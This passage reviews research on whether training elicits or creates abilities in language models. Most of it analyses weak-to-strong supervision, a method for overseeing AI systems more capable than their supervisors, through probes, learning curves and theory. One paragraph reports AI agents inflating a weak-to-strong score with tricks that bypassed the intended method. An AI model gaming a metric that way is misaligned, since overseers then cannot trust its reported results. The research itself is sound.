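The researchers also removed parts of the system, using the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter ORZ pairs. The full system closed about 77% of the gap on MATH-500 and GSM8K. With random categories it closed 20–28%, and with random vectors the base model did worse than with no steering. Steering at random positions lowered the smaller model's score and closed only 28% of the gap for the larger one. So the improvement depended on both where and how the base model was steered, and the reasoning model supplied that information. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* similarly found that about 8% of words, mostly at early planning moments, accounted for most of the gap between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model.

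Some of the gap may have come from the prompts. The base models were told only to answer the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. With the plain prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored slightly below Qwen2.5-7B on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, which suggests that the prompt lowered its scores. A better prompt might have closed part of the gap without any reasoning model. That would support elicitation but weaken the claim that training mainly taught the model when to use each step.

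The low scores for distilled models are also hard to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that better steering vectors might recover more. For R1-Distill-14B, nearly all the steering came from two categories, restating the problem and remarks about the model's own thinking, so the method had little chance to supply other kinds of steps. A comparison of two models trained from the same base is more convincing. Steering closed 60% of the gap for ORZ-32B and 15% for R1-Distill-32B, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning stayed closer to what the base model could already do than distillation did.

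Li and Liu's definition of accessible behavior allows for search and optimization as well as sampling, so successful steering is evidence that the base model could reach these solutions. But the search for that steering relied on a reasoning model that did not exist before training, so the experiment can't show that anyone could have found it with the base model alone.

### Attention heads that emerge during training

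Steering shows what a base model can do with help, while circuit analysis is used to find the parts of a model that contribute to its output. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), by a different team from the Countdown study, used circuit analysis to compare models before and after training. It focused mainly on attention heads, which move information between tokens.

They gave each model an AIME problem followed by the opening of an answer. In the "clean" version, the opening was typical of that model, and in the "corrupted" version it was typical of the other model. For the connection from component *u* to component *v*, they computed

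score = (clean output of *u* − corrupted output of *u*) · average gradient at *v*

The gradient measures how strongly a change in the input to *v* would affect the model's predictions. The researchers averaged it over a series of steps between the corrupted and clean versions. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections, then removed those below a threshold. A head counted as emergent if it remained in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

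Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had 56 heads in its circuit for AIME 2024. Distillation added 32 heads and supervised fine-tuning added 34, while GRPO added only 19 or 20, depending on the training data. New heads accumulated during supervised fine-tuning, but under GRPO they joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways, whereas distillation and supervised fine-tuning add new ones. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues. However, GRPO added many more heads to the circuit of Llama-3.2-1B, so the contrast may depend on the starting model.

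All of these heads existed before training. A head is "emergent" if its connections became important enough to pass the cutoff, which could take only a small change in score. The researchers also ran the two models on different clean text, which can change the circuit even when the weights stay the same. For example, many more heads appeared in Qwen3-8B's circuit when the researchers turned off its thinking mode.

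To test whether the emergent heads mattered, Park and colleagues set the outputs of about 5 to 10 of them to zero. In the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. But switching off heads from the original model's circuit lowered accuracy more on AMC and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, switching off the emergent heads raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%. These results don't show that the emergent heads were generally responsible for better reasoning.

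Another result suggests that some of the heads mattered before training. Switching off the heads that emerged during supervised fine-tuning reduced accuracy almost to zero on three benchmarks. But the scores listed for the intact model are those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before fine-tuning. If the researchers ran the test on that model, as the scores suggest, it already depended on heads that their method labeled emergent.

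The head counts are therefore reasonable evidence that training changed which components mattered most, but weak evidence that it created new computations. A stronger test would be to give both models the same text and switch off the same heads in each. If this damaged reasoning only in the trained model, the heads had probably taken on a new role.

### What a small update rules out

The number of parameters changed in training is another kind of internal evidence. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K while adjusting only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, and the model reached 91% accuracy. They give the starting accuracy as 76% in the text but 88.2% in a table with baselines from an earlier study, so the gain could be 15 points or about 3. Such a small update can't store many new facts or worked solutions,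 and they suggest that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. But the 13 numbers are multipliers for fixed random matrices, and layers can share them. In a later version of the method, described in *How Low Can You Go* (2026), all the adapted attention and feed-forward matrices share the same set of numbers, so changing one number alters weights throughout the network. Such an update could connect existing parts of the model in a new way, much as distillation seems to have connected an existing direction to backtracking, so its small size doesn't show whether the resulting behavior was new.

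## Weak supervision of GPT-4-family models: probes against learning curves

If a base model already represents the right answers to a task, training it on flawed labels might be enough to bring them out. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of weak-to-strong training, tested this idea at OpenAI by fine-tuning large language models on labels from much smaller ones. Its learning curves look like elicitation, because the larger models often improved early and then got worse with more training. But the results from its linear probes look more like new learning, because the right answers were easier to read from a model's activations after training than before.

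### The experiment and its score

The researchers wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the people. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on half of the data with true labels, then had this weak supervisor label the other half. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on true labels as a ceiling.

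All of these were base models with GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. There were three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 datasets, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions. In chess puzzles, the model had to find the best first move. In reward modeling, which used the data behind ChatGPT, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

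The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of zero.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was far smaller than the student, and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. In reward modeling it was usually about 10%.

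Burns and colleagues expected such gains because they thought the supervisor only had to elicit what the student already knew. A student that corrects its supervisor can't have copied the correction from the label, but it might have worked out the right rule from many labels, some of them wrong. Suppose 101 questions all depend on one simple fact, and each label has an independent 60% chance of being right. There is about a 98% chance that most of the labels are right, so a student with no prior knowledge could learn the fact and outperform its supervisor. Beating the supervisor is therefore stronger evidence of elicitation when the supervisor's errors follow a pattern, since averaging the labels would not remove them.

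### What PGR leaves out

PGR compares the student with its supervisor, not with the same model before training. This matters in chess, where pretraining included many games and the base models could already solve some puzzles. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Suppose the supervisor solves 30% of puzzles, the student solves 40%, and the ceiling is 70%. The PGR is 25%, even if the base model solved 45% and training on the weak labels made it worse.

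Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as roughly all of the strong model's knowledge, but fine-tuning on true labels can teach new skills as well as elicit existing knowledge. In another chess experiment, they fine-tuned models on the correct moves for easy puzzles only. The models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did about the same as the base models or slightly worse. If training had brought out a general ability to find the best move, we would expect some improvement on hard puzzles, unless those puzzles were entirely beyond the models' ability. Where true labels teach something new, even perfect elicitation would leave the PGR below 100%.

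A high PGR can also come from something other than elicitation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (not the team that proposed CoT-pass@k) had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 97%, against 23% for the best of four earlier methods that two of the researchers had tuned. But on coding problems, agents wrote and ran unit tests to find the correct solutions, and on math problems they noticed that the most common answer was often right. Neither trick relied on the weak labels or on the student's hidden knowledge. When the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on a production model, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

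### Probes before and after weak supervision

Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's final-layer activations to find out how clearly it represented the right answers. The table gives average accuracy on a subset of the language tasks.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the base model, trained on true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe trained on true labels | 78% |
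| Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels raised probe accuracy from 72% to 78%, closing 60% of the gap between the base model's probe and full fine-tuning (82%). This figure differs from PGR, which measures the gap from the supervisor's accuracy. Both probes learned from true labels, so the extra six points must come from how fine-tuning on weak labels changed the activations. The probe on the weakly trained model was also noticeably more accurate than the model's own answers, so the activations contained information about the truth that the answers did not use.

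One interpretation is that training built a better representation of the task. A probe on the base model's activations reached only 72% accuracy, and a probe on the fine-tuned model's activations did better. On this view, the model learned something new, even though the labels were flawed.

The other interpretation is that the representation already existed and training made it easier to read. A linear probe can miss information that is present in a more complicated form. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two features is active. The two features determine the answer, but a linear classifier can get at most three of their four combinations right. If fine-tuning adds a third feature that is active only when both of these are, a linear classifier can get all four right. The probe's score would jump even though the model already had the two features that determine the answer.

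The choice of layer also matters. The final layer of a base model prepares the next-token prediction, so knowledge about the task may be clearer in an earlier layer. When the research group EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with open models, probes trained on weak labels did slightly better in the middle layers than near either end. The 72% is therefore a minimum for linear probes of the base model, and a probe on another layer might have done better.

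The text of a question often determines its answer, so a powerful enough classifier could find the answer from the text alone, without using the base model. To claim that the base model already had the representation and that training only made it easier to read, researchers have to limit how powerful the classifier can be, much as Li and Liu limit the number of samples when they define accessible behavior.

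Another experiment by Burns and colleagues supports the view that useful representations existed before fine-tuning. They froze the supervisor and the student, trained only a linear classifier on each, and got results broadly similar to those from full fine-tuning. Students could beat their supervisors even though the students' representations could not change. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also found that students did better at stages of pretraining when concepts were easier to read linearly. But full fine-tuning gave higher accuracy than linear classifiers, so existing linear representations can't fully explain the results.

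It is also unclear how much of the six-point gain came from the labels. In reward modeling, Burns and colleagues first trained models to predict the text of the conversations, without showing them which replies people preferred. This step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even when they applied it to the ceiling model too. Exposure to a task's text can evidently help by itself. To test whether this explains the probe result, researchers could fine-tune a model on the same language questions with random labels and then probe it. If accuracy still rose to 78%, the content of the weak labels would not be the cause.

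### Accuracy that rises and then falls

In reward modeling, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training when the supervisor was close to it in size. When the supervisor was much smaller, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new examples, rather than memorizing individual labels.

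To measure the damage, Burns and colleagues compared the student at the end of training with the same student at its best point. Stopping at the best point added about 5 points of PGR in reward modeling and about 15 on the language tasks. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, these gains equal 1 and 3 points of accuracy. Finding the best point requires true labels, which would not be available in practice. Choosing the stopping point from held-out weak labels instead gave about 10 points less PGR on the language tasks.

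Burns and colleagues note that these figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. PGR magnifies the error: if the supervisor and ceiling are 10 points apart, one lucky point of accuracy adds 10 points of PGR. But noise would not explain why the fall appears mainly when the supervisor is much weaker than the student.

Researchers usually read the early rise as elicitation. A few examples are enough to show the student what the task is, and it then answers using what it learned in pretraining, even on questions the supervisor gets wrong. As training continues, the student can reduce its loss further only by matching the labels more closely, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, it should imitate the supervisor exactly, which would reduce PGR to zero. On this account, new learning happens in the later stage, when the student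 learns how its supervisor makes mistakes.

The early rise has other possible causes. Burns and colleagues replaced the output layer with a new classifier for the language tasks, so part of the early improvement may come from the model learning to use it. A network may also learn the correct labels before the wrong ones because the correct ones follow a more regular pattern. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a simplified network.

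A change to the training objective provides better evidence of elicitation. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor:

loss = (1 − α) · (mismatch with the weak label) + α · (mismatch with the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no)

For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term contains almost no outside information about the task, so most of this improvement must come from answers the student already leaned toward. The one piece of outside information is the cutoff for rounding, which the method set so that half of the answers in each batch were yes, matching the balance of the datasets. This made little difference in most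 cases but helped substantially in a few.

The confidence term also reduced the later decline. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, stopping at the best point instead of relying on weak labels raised PGR by about 15 points without the term and about 5 with it. This fits the view that the decline came from imitating errors, because the term penalizes the student less for disagreeing with a wrong label.

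### How the supervisor's errors shape the curve

If the speed of learning reflected only what the student already knew, changing the supervisor's errors should not affect it much. Burns and colleagues tested several kinds of error by flipping enough true labels to match the supervisor's accuracy. In one version they flipped labels at random, and in another they flipped the labels of the longest questions.

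With labels from a real supervisor, the student often improved at first and then learned to reproduce the supervisor's errors. It learned the errors much faster when they fell on the longest questions. When the errors were random, it often kept improving throughout training. The labels were equally accurate in every case, and the student began with the same knowledge. The shape of the learning curve therefore depends heavily on how easily the student can predict the errors, so the shape alone is a poor measure of prior knowledge.

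A more extreme test made imitating the supervisor trivial by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term. The student used the added sentence as an easier way to match the labels, but nothing about it suggests that the student knew less about the task. A PGR near zero is therefore weak evidence that a student lacks the relevant knowledge.

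This result also limits what the main experiments can predict about people supervising more capable AI. Burns and colleagues warn that future models trained on human text may be very good at imitating human mistakes. The student models in their experiments were not especially good at imitating smaller models, so the results may make elicitation look easier than it will be with those future models.

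### Agreement with the supervisor

To measure imitation directly, Burns and colleagues counted how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer on test questions. For yes-or-no questions, this agreement is related to accuracy in a simple way. Where the supervisor is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. Where it is wrong, the student either corrects it or agrees with it. If the supervisor's accuracy is *w* and the student corrects a share *c* of its errors, then

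agreement − student accuracy = (1 − *w*)(1 − 2*c*)

Agreement falls below the student's accuracy only if the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's errors. With the confidence term, this happened in a few settings. With ordinary training, agreement was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy. A student that always answered correctly would agree with the supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, so the extra agreement means the two models shared errors.

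Errors shared by the student and supervisor need not come from imitation, because both models may find the same questions hard. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, and a ceiling model that never saw its labels scores 80%. If the ceiling model is right on 95% of the questions the supervisor gets right and 57.5% of the others, it agrees with the supervisor 74% of the time. Imitation should therefore be measured by how much more often the student agrees with the supervisor than the ceiling model does.

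Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn those errors. This is expected under elicitation if larger models have more knowledge that contradicts the wrong labels. But larger models also make fewer errors in general, so part of the trend would probably appear without any weak labels.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used the ceiling model for comparison, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the same language tasks. They sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had answered correctly.

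On questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student was right 71.9% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to elicitation, since the student could not have learned these answers from the supervisor's labels. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. If they are correct, weak labels can teach a student useful things as well as errors.

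The evidence that the supervisor passed on knowledge is weaker. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right. A second copy of the ceiling model, trained on true labels in a different order, would also get some of them right, because its mistakes would not be exactly the same as the first copy's. Comparing the student with such a copy would show how much of the 42.2% came from the supervisor.

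Goel and colleagues also argue that the usual ceiling is too low, because a student could combine its own knowledge with its supervisor's. On average, the supervisor scored 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the ceiling model 86.3%, for a PGR of about 46%. Counting every question that either the supervisor or the ceiling model answered correctly raises the ceiling to 89.2% and lowers the student's PGR to 33%.

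### Prompting with a few examples

A prompt can test for existing knowledge without changing the model's parameters. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues gave the models either instructions alone or instructions with five correctly solved examples. Most models did poorly, but for the largest ones, the five-example prompts were competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits of information, so these models must already have had nearly everything they needed to answer the questions.

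This is the study's clearest evidence of elicitation. It also meets Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of having a capability, since the prompts did not supply the knowledge the tasks required. But it applies only to the largest models. Smaller models gained much more from fine-tuning than from prompting, which could mean that they lacked the knowledge or were bad at following prompts.

The researchers also used the weak supervisor's labels in the five prompt examples. Accuracy was lower than with true labels, but for the largest students it matched or exceeded that of ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence term still generally did better than this prompting. So for the largest students, ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of weak labels added little beyond what five weak labels in a prompt could elicit.

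Prompting may have worked so well partly because pretraining had covered similar questions. Burns and colleagues think it very likely that the GPT-4 pretraining data included simple science questions like those in one of their datasets. The result would still count as elicitation, but it might make knowledge look easier to elicit than it would be on tasks that people had never written about.

### An image model that had never seen labels

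To avoid this problem, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The students were two vision models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The researchers froze the students and trained only a linear classifier on their activations, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard dataset of labeled photographs. They tested on another 10,000.

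| Student | AlexNet | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students outperformed AlexNet. Their representations could not change, so the gain can't have come from new representations. This is good evidence that a model can develop useful categories before it sees any labels, and that a flawed supervisor can help elicit them.

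The students did have to learn which categories went with which labels, because no one had specified the pairing. As with Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction, whether this counts as elicitation depends on whether having the representation is enough to have the ability.

The experiment also doesn't establish what happened in the language models. It shows that a student can beat its supervisor without changing its representation, but the language models' activations did change during fine-tuning, and the probes became more accurate.

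### How far the two tests are comparable

The probes and the learning curves conflict partly because the most detailed curves are for reward modeling, while the probe averages are for language tasks.

| | Probe averages | Most detailed learning curves |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A subset of the language datasets | Reward modeling |
| Standard length of training | Two epochs | One epoch |
| Early stopping | Yes, based on weak labels | No |
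| Usual PGR with ordinary training | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | About 10% |
| When the researchers measured | Before and after fine-tuning | Throughout training |

Burns and colleagues give learning curves for some language datasets, and these also show accuracy falling late in training. But their plots number the datasets instead of naming them, and they report probe results only as an average, so a reader can't match a dataset's curve with its probe accuracy.

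Even on the same dataset, the two tests could differ without contradicting each other. The curve tracks the model's answers, which training pushes toward the supervisor's labels, while the probe uses true labels to find the correct answer in the model's activations. A student could represent the correct answer more clearly than before while learning to give the supervisor's answer instead.

Probing one student at many points during training would show whether this happens. If the probe's accuracy kept rising after the student's own accuracy began to fall, the student would be learning to imitate its supervisor while the truth remained recoverable from its final layer. If both fell together, training on the supervisor's errors would be making the truth harder to recover, and the 78% would depend on having stopped training early enough. A rise confined to the first few hundred examples would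 suggest that the change in the representation was part of the quick early gain, and the probe result would then be weaker evidence of slow new learning.

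## Explanations for the split between probes and learning curves

Burns and colleagues found that training on weak labels made the right answers easier to read from a student model's activations, yet long training on them often made the student's own answers worse. Both can happen in one network if its output layer learns the errors in the weak labels while its earlier layers still represent the right answers. Several mathematical models of weak-to-strong training explain parts of this pattern, but they differ in what the student must know beforehand.

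### A two-feature example

Suppose the layer just before a student's output carries two features, each of which points to yes or no. A truth feature points to the correct answer on 90% of questions. A shortcut feature always matches the supervisor's label, perhaps because the supervisor answers yes whenever a question is long. The supervisor is right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the truth feature. The labels match the shortcut on every question, but they match the truth feature on only

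0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

Suppose also that the truth feature is the stronger signal, with values of +3 and −3 compared with +1 and −1 for the shortcut. The output layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is positive. If both weights start at zero, the first training step gives each feature an effect on the output proportional to its squared size times its correlation with the labels:

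truth feature: 3² × (0.66 − 0.34) = 2.88

shortcut feature: 1² × (1 − 0) = 1

At first, the student follows the truth feature when the features conflict, so 90% of its answers are right. With more training, the effect of the truth feature levels off, because 34% of the labels contradict it. No label contradicts the shortcut, so its weight keeps growing. Eventually the student always gives the supervisor's answer, and its accuracy falls to 70%. A linear probe trained on true labels would still score 90%, because the truth feature has not changed.

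The probe's score can also rise. If the truth feature was right 80% of the time before training, the weak labels matched it on 62% of questions. Improving the feature's accuracy to 90% raises the match to 66% and lowers the training loss, even though the labels are often wrong. But once the shortcut accounts for all the labels, a better truth feature no longer lowers the loss. In this example, the truth should therefore become more readable early in training, before the student's answers get worse.

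Burns and colleagues cite a precedent for this kind of split. In a 2023 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, networks trained on biased labels gave heavily biased answers but still represented the intended concept in a form that a linear classifier could decode.

### Learning the correct labels first

The example assumes that the student has a truth feature before training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* does not make this assumption, because its student starts with small random weights, but it produces a similar learning curve.

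Each input in this model has three parts, two with signals about the label and one with noise. An easy signal always points in the same direction for a given label, while a hard signal can appear with either sign. The supervisor is a linear network, so the two signs cancel out and it has to guess on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student is a two-layer nonlinear network that can use both kinds of signal.

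Some inputs contain both an easy signal and a hard one. The supervisor labels these correctly because of the easy signal, and the student learns the hard signal from them. The paper proves that, with enough data, the student reaches an early point in training when it gives the true answer for every training example, including the mislabeled ones, and makes almost no errors on new inputs. In a simulation with 20,000 weakly labeled examples, the supervisor scored 85%. The student came close to 100%, but its accuracy declined with further training.

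The researchers observed this decline but did not prove it must happen. Their explanation is that examples the student already gets right soon have little influence on training. If the student gives the true answer a probability of 99%, a wrong label pulls on its output 99 times as hard as a correct one. The wrong labels can then outweigh the more numerous correct ones and make the student forget the hard signals.

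This account predicts the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw. But it weakens the case for calling the early rise elicitation, because the student knew nothing at the start and everything it learned was new.

In this account, the student's output layer is fixed, so it cannot drift away from the features beneath it. A probe should improve early and then get worse as the student forgets the hard signals, whereas in the two-feature example the truth remains readable throughout. Burns and colleagues stopped training early on the language tasks they probed, so their result fits both accounts.

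More training does not always do harm in this model. With 2,000 examples, the student fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones, and still outperformed its supervisor. It had fitted the wrong labels largely by memorizing noise in individual inputs, which did little harm to its accuracy on new inputs. With 75 examples, it did no better than the supervisor. A test on altered images of handwritten digits gave a similar but less certain pattern. The student's advantage peaked at about 2 points, with 1,000 to 1,500 examples, but accuracy varied by a similar amount between runs.

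### Fitting every weak label without harm

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, extend the idea of harmless memorization to a case where the supervisor's labels are barely better than random guesses and the student fits all of them exactly. The student's accuracy on new inputs can still rise from chance to nearly perfect as the number of weakly labeled examples grows.

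The student in this model is a linear classifier on fixed features, which represent what a network learned in pretraining. There are far more features than training examples. The features vary most along a few favored directions, one of which determines the true answer. The supervisor has a subset of the same features, with less emphasis on the favored directions. The student could therefore copy the supervisor perfectly, but among the classifiers that fit the labels, training selects the one with the smallest weights. A classifier needs less weight to use a direction with large variation, so this choice favors the direction that determines the true answer.

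The result shows that a student can match every wrong label in its training data without imitating the supervisor on new questions. It cannot explain why Burns and colleagues' probes improved, because the student's features never change, so a probe would score the same before and after training. It also describes only the end of training, so it doesn't predict a rise followed by a fall. It most closely matches the experiments in which Burns and colleagues froze both models and trained only linear classifiers.

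A decline can still occur when the features are fixed, as the two-feature example shows. Medvedev and colleagues (2025) also study students that learn only a linear layer on random features. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear*, early stopping is essential in their setting because the student trains on effectively unlimited weakly labeled data. Whether fitting the supervisor harms the student therefore depends on the amount of data and on how easily the student's features can express the supervisor's errors.

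In some versions of Wu and Sahai's model, the student fails when it trains on the small set of true labels that the supervisor learned from, but succeeds when it trains on the supervisor's much larger set of poor labels. A standard statistical method also cannot find the favored directions from the unlabeled inputs. The student's features make the answer easier to learn, but the student still needs information from the supervisor's labels about which direction matters.

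### Strengthening a feature from pretraining

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) let the student's features change. The task is to predict a reward that is the sum of several components, each depending on one direction in the input. Pretraining has narrowed each direction to a small subspace but has not identified the direction itself.

The student then trains on one component, using labels from a supervisor that specializes in it. The student generates its own inputs, which lie almost entirely in the relevant subspace. If that subspace has *s* dimensions, a substantial share of the student's hidden units line up with the right direction after roughly *s*^(3/2) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of examples does not depend on the size of the full input. In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, the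 cosine similarity between suitable units and the right direction started at about 0.1 or more and reached about 0.95 within 10,000 steps.

This result gives a reason for probes to improve. The proof covers only rewards that are the same for an input and its mirror image, which a linear classifier applied directly to the inputs cannot detect. Once hidden units line up with the right direction, a probe should be able to read the reward from their activations much more easily. Before then, the student had information about the task, but not in linear form.

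Awano and Suzuki call this elicitation because the subspace came from pretraining. But the student still had to find one direction among 128 dimensions, and someone who counts only the direction as knowledge would call finding it new learning. The theorem supports an intermediate view, in which pretraining narrows the search to the subspace and the student uses the weak labels to find the direction within it.

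However, the theorem assumes the supervisor is already nearly right, and it doesn't guarantee that the student's features will be more accurate than the supervisor's errors allow. The theorem's student surpasses its supervisor by keeping its other abilities, whereas Burns and colleagues' students gave better answers than their supervisors on the task itself. The analysis also leaves out how the output layer learns, so it cannot show the layer fitting the supervisor's errors.

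For comparison, the simulation included a run of ordinary fine-tuning on true labels. After 20 million steps, this run had not finished learning the direction and had pulled units for another component toward it. But it used inputs from the whole space and did not transform the labels as the weak-to-strong run did, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than true ones.

| Model | What the student starts with | What training changes | Does accuracy rise and then fall? | Does the truth become easier to read? |
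|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature example | A truth feature and a shortcut | Output weights and possibly the truth feature | Yes | Yes, if the truth feature improves |
| *From Linear to Nonlinear* | Random weights | First layer | Yes, though only the rise has a proof | Yes at first, but probably not after long training |
| Wu and Sahai | Fixed features that emphasize the truth | Output weights | Not studied | No |
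| Awano and Suzuki | A subspace that contains the right direction | First layer | Not studied | Yes |

None of the three published analyses derives the full pattern, in which accuracy falls while probes can still read the truth. Deriving it would require a model in which both the features and the output layer learn from a supervisor that makes systematic errors.

### Attempts to repeat the experiments

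*Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) reports that linear probes improved after weak-to-strong training, with larger gains for sentiment than for intent. This agrees with Burns and colleagues but is weak confirmation. The paper describes GPT-4-family models accessed through OpenAI's API and does not explain how the researchers obtained the internal activations that probes require. Several of its main results also match those of Burns and colleagues, including the gain in median PGR from the confidence term.

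EleutherAI used models that anyone can download, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervising the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement, so the basic effect is not specific to OpenAI's models. The added reward for confidence, which greatly helped Burns and colleagues' largest students, improved results on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

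EleutherAI also trained probes on the middle layer of the untuned Llama model, using the supervisor's labels. These probes did worse than the fine-tuned student on many datasets and occasionally did better. Using them to remove or replace suspicious labels before fine-tuning did not reliably help. The team suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

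Burns and colleagues found that student models fine-tuned on weak labels still contained information that a probe could read but the models' answers did not use. They suggested using this information by training a probe on the fine-tuned model, again with weak labels. EleutherAI's probes of the untuned model did not test this method.

### A few true labels after many weak ones

If weak training leaves the truth readable but skews the output layer, training on a few true labels afterward should correct many of the answers. Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested a related approach in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* to find the best way to spend a labeling budget. They used the same pair of models as EleutherAI and fine-tuned Llama on weak labels, then on true labels for different questions.

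They priced a true label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10, in a fictitious currency. The table shows the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over language datasets, and the share of weak labels that produced it.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, buying only weak labels worked best, because a few dozen true labels were not enough to train on. With a large budget, weak labels were unnecessary. A mixture worked best for budgets in between, such as roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 true ones at $257.

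A split between features and output layer would explain the mixture's success, but there are other explanations. The second stage also updated earlier layers, so the true labels may have improved the features as well as how the model used them. To isolate the output layer, researchers could freeze the rest of the model after weak training and compare how many true labels each version needs to reach the same accuracy.

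Mallen and Belrose argue that these tasks are best understood as elicitation. They often found that a few dozen or a few hundred labeled questions improved a model's answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that pretraining had already taught the model roughly how to answer. Adding two weakly labeled examples to each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of $65, which supports their view. In related tests, it made little difference whether the labels in the prompt were accurate, so the examples probably helped by making the task clear.

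With up to 170 weak labels and no true ones at the $17 budget, accuracy was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still rising when the model had thousands of true labels. The early improvement is good evidence that the model already had some relevant knowledge, but it doesn't show that the later improvement also came from that knowledge.

Model size also mattered. On questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, 256 or 1,024 true labels brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama knew but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached about 92% with only 10 examples, the minimum the company's service allowed. This result is harder to interpret than the comparison between the two Llama models because GPT-4o-mini's training before release may have made such questions especially easy.

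### Whether the probe learned the task itself

A probe that trains on true labels may learn the task from those labels instead of finding an answer the model already represents. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. In their method, researchers give each word in a vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with language, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. The researchers then compute

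selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A high score on both tasks means the probe can learn almost any labeling, so its success on the real task reveals little about the model.

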